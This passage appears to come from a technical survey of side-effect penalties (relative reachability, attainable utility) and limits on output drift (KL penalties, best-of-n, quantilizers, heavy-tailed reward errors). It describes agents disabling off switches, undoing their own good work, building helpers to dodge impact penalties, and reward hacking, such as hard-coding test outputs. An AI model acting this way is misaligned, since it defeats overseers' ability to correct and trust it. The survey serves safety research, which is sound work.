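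Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The idea is that an action which greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also affects the goal its designers should have given it.

For the same grid, take three auxiliary rewards that each pay one point per step, again with γ = 0.9:

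| One point per step while | Do nothing | Enter the vase's cell | Enter the empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vase is intact | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| the robot is at the start | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| the robot is at the goal | 7.29 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Total absolute change | 0 | 10.71 | 1.71 |

The scale is 27.29, so the penalty is 0.39λ for breaking the vase and 0.06λ for using the empty cell. These penalties match those from relative reachability only because of the rewards chosen. Without the reward for an intact vase, both moves would have a penalty of 0.10λ, which would not protect the vase. Turner and colleagues mostly used reward functions that give every state a random value, so it is very unlikely that none of them depends on a particular object.

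AUP also penalizes increases in ability, such as the robot's move toward the goal in the last row of rewards. This discourages the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would let someone shut the agent down, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains can hinder improvements that people would like.

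### Three baselines and their faults

Both measures need a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this baseline is a reference for measuring change, not a standard of good performance. The world in which the agent does nothing can be bad, and each common baseline can lead an agent to behave strangely.

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for every change since it began, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a restaurant environment where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal cell, but once the customer eats the sushi, many states can no longer be reached. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored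 0.8.

*Inaction since the start* compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, so the agent can let the customer eat without penalty. But this gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so saving it incurs a penalty at every later step. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The agent scored 0 under relative reachability with discounting, compared with 0.98 under no penalty. Arbital describes a larger version, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the number of deaths per year unchanged.

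The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent receives a penalty only once for saving the vase and has no reason to put it back. All penalties with this baseline did well on the sushi and vase tests. The comparison must include later steps, because a vase that the agent puts on a belt breaks only several steps later. The program therefore predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without the latest action.

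One problem with stepwise inaction is that doing nothing may itself be disastrous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops steering because that looks like the least disruptive choice. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the penalty ignores any smaller damage that the crash would cause anyway. Stepwise inaction also removes the incentive to undo effects that should be undone. A robot that opens a gate to carry out the trash is penalized for opening it, but not for leaving it open afterwards.

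### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues also tested the penalties in an environment where a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and cannot get it out again. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three baselines, and the simple irreversibility penalty scored 0. However, they chose the strength of each penalty using the true score, which a designer would not have.

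Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five small worlds. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt and stopping a pallet on its way to a person:

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with planning | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
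| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP without a world model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The version of relative reachability in this test used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with AUP's settings, so the table mostly compares the two sets of settings. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards, although five were enough in the crate world.

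AUP without a world model fails to stop an agent from disabling its off switch because it compares each action only with waiting one step. An agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now adds only one point to a reward for staying active. With γ = 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown would give a difference of about 250 points.

### Results in SafeLife

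Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in a less predictable world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent earns points for building gray patterns or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns grow nearby but do not affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

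Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. That number became the reward. A second network learned how high the agent could raise it, and the agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty. The comparison is with PPO, which had no penalty:

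| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | 27.8% | higher than PPO's |
| Build, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build, with cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

A much simpler penalty counted the cells that differed from the starting state. With it, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP when removing red cells and when building among many green patterns. Little changes by itself in those levels, so the starting state is a good baseline. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty than with AUP, and usually earned none where new cells appeared at random. AUP's advantage was that it hardly penalized changes the agent could reverse, such as moving a crate.

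These results show that AUP can work in a world with billions of states, but the reason it works is not fully clear. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards, although using more had helped in the gridworlds. The main comparison tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, and results varied with the randomly generated set of levels.

### Distant effects

A common objection to impact measures is that every action eventually affects everything. Moving a thumb shifts distant atoms, and a butterfly may alter next year's weather. If every action counts as having the maximum impact, they all receive the same penalty, and the penalty no longer affects what the agent does. Arbital warns that this problem might appear only once an AI's model of the world becomes detailed enough, so that the AI behaves cautiously in training and recklessly later.

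Armstrong and Levinstein reply that impact should include only changes that someone could predict. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this swings a close election, the effect is enormous, but it should count as low impact because the AI could not have foreseen it. An objection on Arbital is that this fix might seem to permit releasing a poison as long as nobody knows who will be hurt. A good description of the world could handle that case if somebody included deaths in it, because the expected number of deaths rises even if the victims' names are unknown.

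In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure which ignores human values entirely probably can't be useful. For example, whether it matters that a bucket of water falls into a swimming pool depends on whether people had some special use for the water. She suggests building some human preferences into the measure, for instance by giving more weight to states that people care about. This gives up some simplicity, but a separate impact penalty may still be easier to inspect than a single learned reward.

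### Helper agents

An agent might also have others do the work. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each correctly predicts that stopping would change almost nothing, because the other would finish the job. Both therefore measure their own impact as close to zero, however large their combined effect. An agent that starts alone could build such a backup itself.

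Armstrong and Levinstein propose using this effect deliberately. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one computing the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each measures its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each coordinate has little impact, but together they save the Earth. For the same reason, several low-impact AIs could do great harm together. Making each AI indifferent to the others would prevent this, but Armstrong and Levinstein call it a patch that doesn't prove there are no other loopholes.

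AUP has its own version of the problem because it measures only what the agent itself can do. Suppose that an agent can score 10 on some auxiliary reward, and that with an obedient helper it could score 100. Building that helper would incur a large penalty. But if the helper hinders the agent just enough to keep the agent's best score at 10, the penalty for that reward is zero, even though the helper could score 100. Looking further ahead doesn't remove this loophole, because the agent's ability stays the same. None of the gridworlds let an agent build anything like a helper, so those results provide little evidence about how likely this is.

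### How strong the penalty should be

If the penalty is weak, the agent maximizes its reward as before, and if it is strong, the agent does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing equaled the penalty weight, λ. The task reward was 1, so no agent finished when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made AUP more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

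The usual advice is to start with a strong penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Whether this is safe depends on how the measure ranks the plans. Suppose a modest plan earns 0.6 with an impact of 0.1, and a disastrous plan earns 1 with an impact of 2. As λ falls from 10, the agent does nothing until λ reaches 6 and then carries out the modest plan. But if the measure gives the disastrous plan an impact of only 0.15, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to carrying out the disastrous plan when λ reaches about 6.7. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump, and add that there may be no safe value of μ, since even the news that an AI had done something could change the world a great deal.

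Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the strength during use, raising it after each observed failure and lowering it after safe actions, which suits only failures that people can notice and afford. (Quantilizers, which choose at random among an ordinary policy's better actions, avoid having to measure impact at all.)

### Predicting the effects

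An agent can avoid only the side effects it predicts. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the planning version of AUP also had a perfect model. The SafeLife agents had no such model and learned their auxiliary values from experience, but they could make mistakes over millions of training steps, and the penalty doesn't prevent damage during training.

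Agents outside simulations don't have a perfect model of their environment and can't practice without risking harm. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes a database, and argues that language-model agents mostly have no way to predict the indirect effects of such an action. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) considers existing impact measures hard to apply to advanced agents because these agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe. Doing nothing is also harder to define in these environments than in a gridworld.

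Some of the idea survives in simpler forms. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces current work on agents' tools back to relative reachability and mentions POLAR, a guard program that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. Such a program only needs to check whether someone could undo an action, not how much of the world the action would change.

### Limiting ability instead of effects

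Relative reachability and AUP limit changes in what the agent could bring about, rather than limiting its effects directly. As with limits on weights or noise, this leaves open how large an effect can be while the limited quantity hardly changes.

It can be large. Suppose that a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key. The robot can unlock the door whenever it likes, so every state it could reach before is still within reach. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in at most k steps either way, the best possible score on any reward between 0 and 1 per step differs between them by at most

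(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With their γ of 0.97 and a lock that takes one step to open, the difference is at most 1, while an irreversible change could be penalized by up to 33. Under stepwise inaction, the robot receives this small penalty once. Leaving the door locked for a month adds nothing to it, because doing nothing would also leave the door locked. The penalty doesn't reflect the person's large loss of ability, because it measures only what the robot can do.

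AUP can also make the opposite error and penalize harmless changes. An agent that learns a useful skill, or gains access to a tool it will never misuse, changes its abilities a great deal but may harm nobody. AUP penalizes these changes by design, giving up some useful work to reduce the chance that an agent gains power its designers didn't intend.

Turner and colleagues argue that preserving the agent's abilities lets it do well if designers later notice a mistake and correct the reward, because its earlier actions won't have destroyed the means to do so. This works only if someone notices in time and the agent accepts the correction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) therefore uses an extension of AUP as one of five separate objectives. The other four are deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task.

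## Limits on the output distribution and what they still permit

A limit on a model's output distribution compares how likely each text, image or video is before and after optimization, so it can be applied without predicting an output's effects on the world. Here the outcome is the distribution itself, and the control variable is whatever changes it, such as the model's weights or the rule for choosing among samples.

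### Ways to impose the limit

The standard KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy drifts from the base model but doesn't cap the drift, so the total drift depends on how much reward is available. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) could not find a penalty weight that worked for their agent. A large weight kept it from learning, and with a smaller one the reward outweighed the penalty as soon as the agent found a high-reward strategy. They instead built a hard cap into the network, so that the KL over a whole conversation can't exceed a chosen limit.

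Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. A program draws n outputs, scores them and keeps the best. For any output, let u be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. For an ordinary output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nu^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so

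KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A widely used formula gives the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original model as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples. In their counterexample, the model gives two answers equally often, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Their expression for each output's new probability also implies that no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the original model.

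A program can also draw a pool of ordinary outputs and pick one at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/α). This approximates the distribution that KL-penalized training aims for. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to unfinished images. The method generates four images in parallel, scores quick previews and copies the promising ones. It uses the weakest reweighting that reaches a target average reward, which in theory gives the distribution closest in KL to the base among those that reach the target. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it matched the overall GenEval score of best-of-8 with 42% fewer network evaluations. But the method returns only the highest-scoring of the four finished images, and this last selection adds drift from the base that the theory doesn't account for.

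Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different rule, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by reward and draws at random from the top share q. With q = 0.01, each output in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely and all others get zero probability. No output's probability can exceed 1/q times its base value, and the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01.

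The cap on ratios gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward. With q = 0.01, if the base model's outputs cause $1 of damage on average, the quantilizer's cause at most $100 on average, even if the reward doesn't account for damage. For an agent, the cap has to apply to the whole plan, because three successive choices, each with q = 0.01, could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as under the base model.

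### The same budget and a rare event

Suppose that the base model produces a disastrous output once in a million draws, and that the proxy reward scores it above everything else. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise its probability to at most

0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000.

Now allow any distribution within 4.6 nats of the base, which is the quantilizer's own KL. Let p be the disaster's base probability and x its new one. By the data-processing inequality, the KL is at least as large as the KL that remains after sorting all outputs into "disaster" and "everything else":

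x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

An optimizer can achieve this minimum by multiplying the probability of every disastrous output by one factor and that of every other output by another. With p = 0.000001 and x = 0.38, the first term is 4.88 and the second is −0.30, for a total of about 4.6 nats. The KL limit therefore allows the disaster in 38% of outputs. Making it certain would take only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, about three times as much.

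The table compares several limits. The ones on ratios, chi-squared, KL and TV are each just loose enough to allow the quantilizer, and best-of-n uses the n with the same KL:

| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times as likely | 0.0001 |
| Best of 271 outputs | 0.00027 |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 0.01 |
| KL at most 4.6 nats | 0.38 |
| TV at most 0.99 | 0.99 |

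Cohen and colleagues also reject TV as a limit. They prove that under a cap on TV, only actions that maximize the proxy reward become more likely, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

A rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. A service that answers a million requests a day would produce the disaster about 100 times a day, compared with once a day under the base model.

### Over-optimization curves

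A language model that has drifted too far in pursuit of a reward may repeat itself, switch languages or write fluent mathematics with badly wrong answers, according to Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much drift helps before it starts to do harm. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy models learned from these labels, and the researchers then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

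best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimized against a proxy reward model and scored the outputs with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. With more optimization, the gold score rose, peaked and fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fits d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted coefficients, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). The formula was chosen using data up to 6 nats of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to 10 nats, where n was 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

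Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method can be wrong for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement learning formula to these curves, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

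Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of drift depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average true reward can rise by at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)})

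where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data matters because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln N) above average. Once K reaches roughly ln(sM), further drift can't help. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds just 6.2 nats to the useful budget.

The experiments testing this used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although ln M itself fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Nobody knows s for a real model, so the formula describes how a budget should grow with the data but not where it should start. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

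### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Gains and losses in financial markets follow the same pattern.

Write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error X. An optimizer can pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of outputs with X above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average error then rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs has an error above t. The KL is roughly

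(c/t) ln[(c/t)/P(X > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, even a tiny KL limit allows arbitrarily high proxy reward.

Suppose that the proxy reward X has P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c = 100 and t = 1,000,000. The probability of an output with X > t rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to c/t, or one in 10,000. This adds 150 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of only 0.003 nats. The other 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs are no better than before, so the average true value hardly changes unless true value is also heavy-tailed. Someone who inspected 1,000 outputs would probably see nothing unusual. If P(X > t) were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

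The result also covers KL limits on the states an agent visits, so KL-based occupancy penalties have the same weakness. But Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit when the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Real errors are probably not independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues use this to explain why Gao's gold scores eventually fell.

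"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails. The paper's theorem proves that harmful low-KL policies exist, but not that training would find them.

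### When the base model is uncertain

A base model usually predicts how people write or act, and nobody has checked all of its predictions. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.1% because it has only limited data on that person's behavior. An agent that copies the base model has zero KL divergence from the base model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

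Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is worst in new situations. Their ideal predictor weighs every computer program that could explain the behavior so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. For any program that imitates the person, there is another that does the same until some event that has never happened before, and then follows a plan with nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit the past behavior equally well. If the switch adds D bits to the program, the predictor gives the switch a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴰ, so an agent can adopt the plan with a KL divergence from the predictor of only about D ln 2 nats. For D = 20, that is about 14 nats over the agent's lifetime.

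More data about the person helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. But the argument relies on a predictor that no computer could run, and it matters only if plans with nearly the maximum reward are dangerous.

Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, both as the base model and as the student in a chat. The agent played the teacher and earned reward when a sentiment program rated the student's replies as positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole chat, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. The first few silences accounted for most of the KL, since after them the base model also assigned a high probability to further silence.

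GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 84.7% with the 10-nat agents. When the researchers made the chats longer without raising the total budget, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose. Behavior can therefore change substantially even when the average KL per token is low. These results come from six agents, because the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

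A limit of 10 nats allows an output to become certain only if its base probability is at least about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent, so the agents had probably drifted more than 10 nats from real conversation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have kept the probability of a one-in-22,000 event below 0.5%, but only because its budget is smaller. With q = 1/22,000, the quantilizer could have been silent every time.

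"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes a cautious base model for imitating a person. The model considers every reasonably plausible explanation of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns it. If the correct explanation is among them, no action is more likely under the model than under the person's own policy, so a limit on KL divergence from the model also limits divergence from the person. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. In theory these requests become rare, but nobody knows how to compute such a model, even approximately, for a large network.

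### A video generator anchored to real footage

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that scores unfinished videos in compressed form. With nothing to hold it back, the generator produced blurred videos after about 15 training steps and collapsed by step 100. They then added an anchor, which is an extra training loss for failing to predict real videos from noisy versions of them:

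| Training step | Reward | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The reward kept rising while the videos became increasingly still. By the end, the reward model gave generated videos an average of 0.781 and real ones only 0.540. (A second table in the paper gives different figures for a fixed reward at step 500, with more motion and lower image quality, so the damage may vary between runs.)

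This anchor penalizes some kinds of drift but, unlike a hard KL limit, sets no maximum. Like MIRA's penalty, it also doesn't measure the distance between old and new outputs. The study therefore shows that training on real data alongside a reward may not prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't show what a strict KL cap would have done.

Su and colleagues got better results by retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos before each update and pulling the generator's internal features toward those of real videos. After 600 steps, the motion score was 86.72, but image quality was 64.40, still below its starting value. Updating the reward model was not enough by itself. In a version that did not match features to real videos and used a different score target, the motion score fell to 16.67 by step 450.

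### The KL penalty in reasoning training

In research on training models to reason, some versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, but several of the methods and experiments described earlier leave it out. Those experiments mostly used fairly small models, and they don't establish what companies do with their leading models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that methods such as GRPO only approximate the standard objective, so even training with a penalty may not reach the distribution that the formula predicts.

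The main argument for dropping the penalty is that a program that checks mathematical answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the model drifts. But Wang and colleagues point out that such programs usually check only the final answer. A lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a coding agent can pass its tests by writing the expected outputs into its code.

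### Averages that hide rare prompts

In practice, engineers average the KL over a set of prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. If the high-KL prompts make up 1% of use, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Drift on training prompts is an even weaker guide to other kinds of prompts. If training changes only the answers to messages containing a certain phrase, and no training prompt contains that phrase, the measured KL is zero. Luo and colleagues raised the same objection about old tasks. The benefits of a penalty on training prompts can carry over to other prompts, as they did against emergent misalignment, but the measured KL doesn't guarantee this.

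Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of bad cases instead. They take 5,000 prompts with safe answers and let Δ be the fall in an answer's log-probability during fine-tuning. No more than 5% of the answers may have a Δ above 0.1. Because a count like this provides no useful gradient, they replace it with

average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05

The expression inside the average is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds 0.1, so this condition is enough to enforce the 5% limit. With these numbers the expression simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the average loss, counting improvements as zero, must stay below 0.005 nats. The method still limits an average, but much more strictly than usual. A loss of 5 nats could affect at most one answer in 1,000.

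Their training program changes an update only if it would break the limit, and then makes the smallest correction that prevents this, much like a robot's safety filter. They report that it consistently outperformed existing defenses on three models when half the fine-tuning data was harmful. The limit covers only the kinds of prompts in the safety set, and it holds only approximately because each update uses a small batch of those prompts.

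They also describe an exponential version, which limits the *entropic risk*

(1/λ) ln E[exp(λΔ)]

With a small λ, this is close to the ordinary average. With a large λ, the worst cases dominate.

### Stricter limits on rare outputs

The same formula connects KL to the stricter limits in the earlier table. Replacing Δ with the log-ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, and averaging under the new distribution, gives

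(1/λ) ln E_π[(π/π₀)^λ]

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the KL divergence. At λ = 1 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as λ approaches infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Raising λ makes the limit depend more on the outputs whose probabilities have risen most.

In the heavy-tailed example, the trick has a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 10¹⁰. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind Laidlaw's theorem, the average error can rise by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the base model. That standard deviation is 0.87 here, so capping chi-squared at 1 limits the rise to 0.87. If the standard deviation is infinite, this bound gives no limit, but a cap on ratios still limits the rise as long as the average error under the base model is finite. With q = 0.01, the average error in the example can rise from 1.5 to at most 7.

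These stricter limits are harder to check. An output that appears once in 10,000 draws can account for nearly all of the chi-squared divergence, and a sample of 1,000 draws will usually miss it. With a language model, a program can enforce a cap on probability ratios during generation, because it can calculate each finished text's probability under both the optimized model (π) and the original (π₀). It keeps a text with probability min(1, Bπ₀/π) and otherwise draws another. If it keeps at least half of the texts it draws, no text can become more than 2B times as likely as it was under the original model.

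Limiting the range of the reward has a similar effect when training uses the standard KL penalty. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the optimal distribution makes no output more than exp(R/α) times as likely. With R = 1 and α = 0.217, the cap is about 100. Training may not reach this optimum, so the cap may not hold in practice. Kwa and colleagues also warn that limiting rewards can distort the task. For example, a trading agent would have no reason to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

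### What a tight limit costs

A limit on rare disasters also limits rare successes. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. With a budget of 4.6 nats, a quantilizer can raise this to at most 10%, while a KL limit allows 75%. Solving it every time takes 6.9 nats under either limit. The difference is much smaller when rewards are normally distributed. The quantilizer then raises the average reward by 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 3.03 for the best distribution under the same KL limit.

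A tight limit also preserves the base model's most common faults. Removing a fault that appears in a share b of outputs takes at least ln[1/(1 − b)] nats, which is 0.1 for a fault in 10% of outputs, 2.3 for one in 90% and 6.9 for one in 99.9%. Loosening the limit doesn't help if the reward doesn't penalize the fault.

Engineers can avoid some of these drawbacks by examining an improved model and making it the new base. However, drift from the original model accumulates with each change of base, as it does over repeated policy updates.
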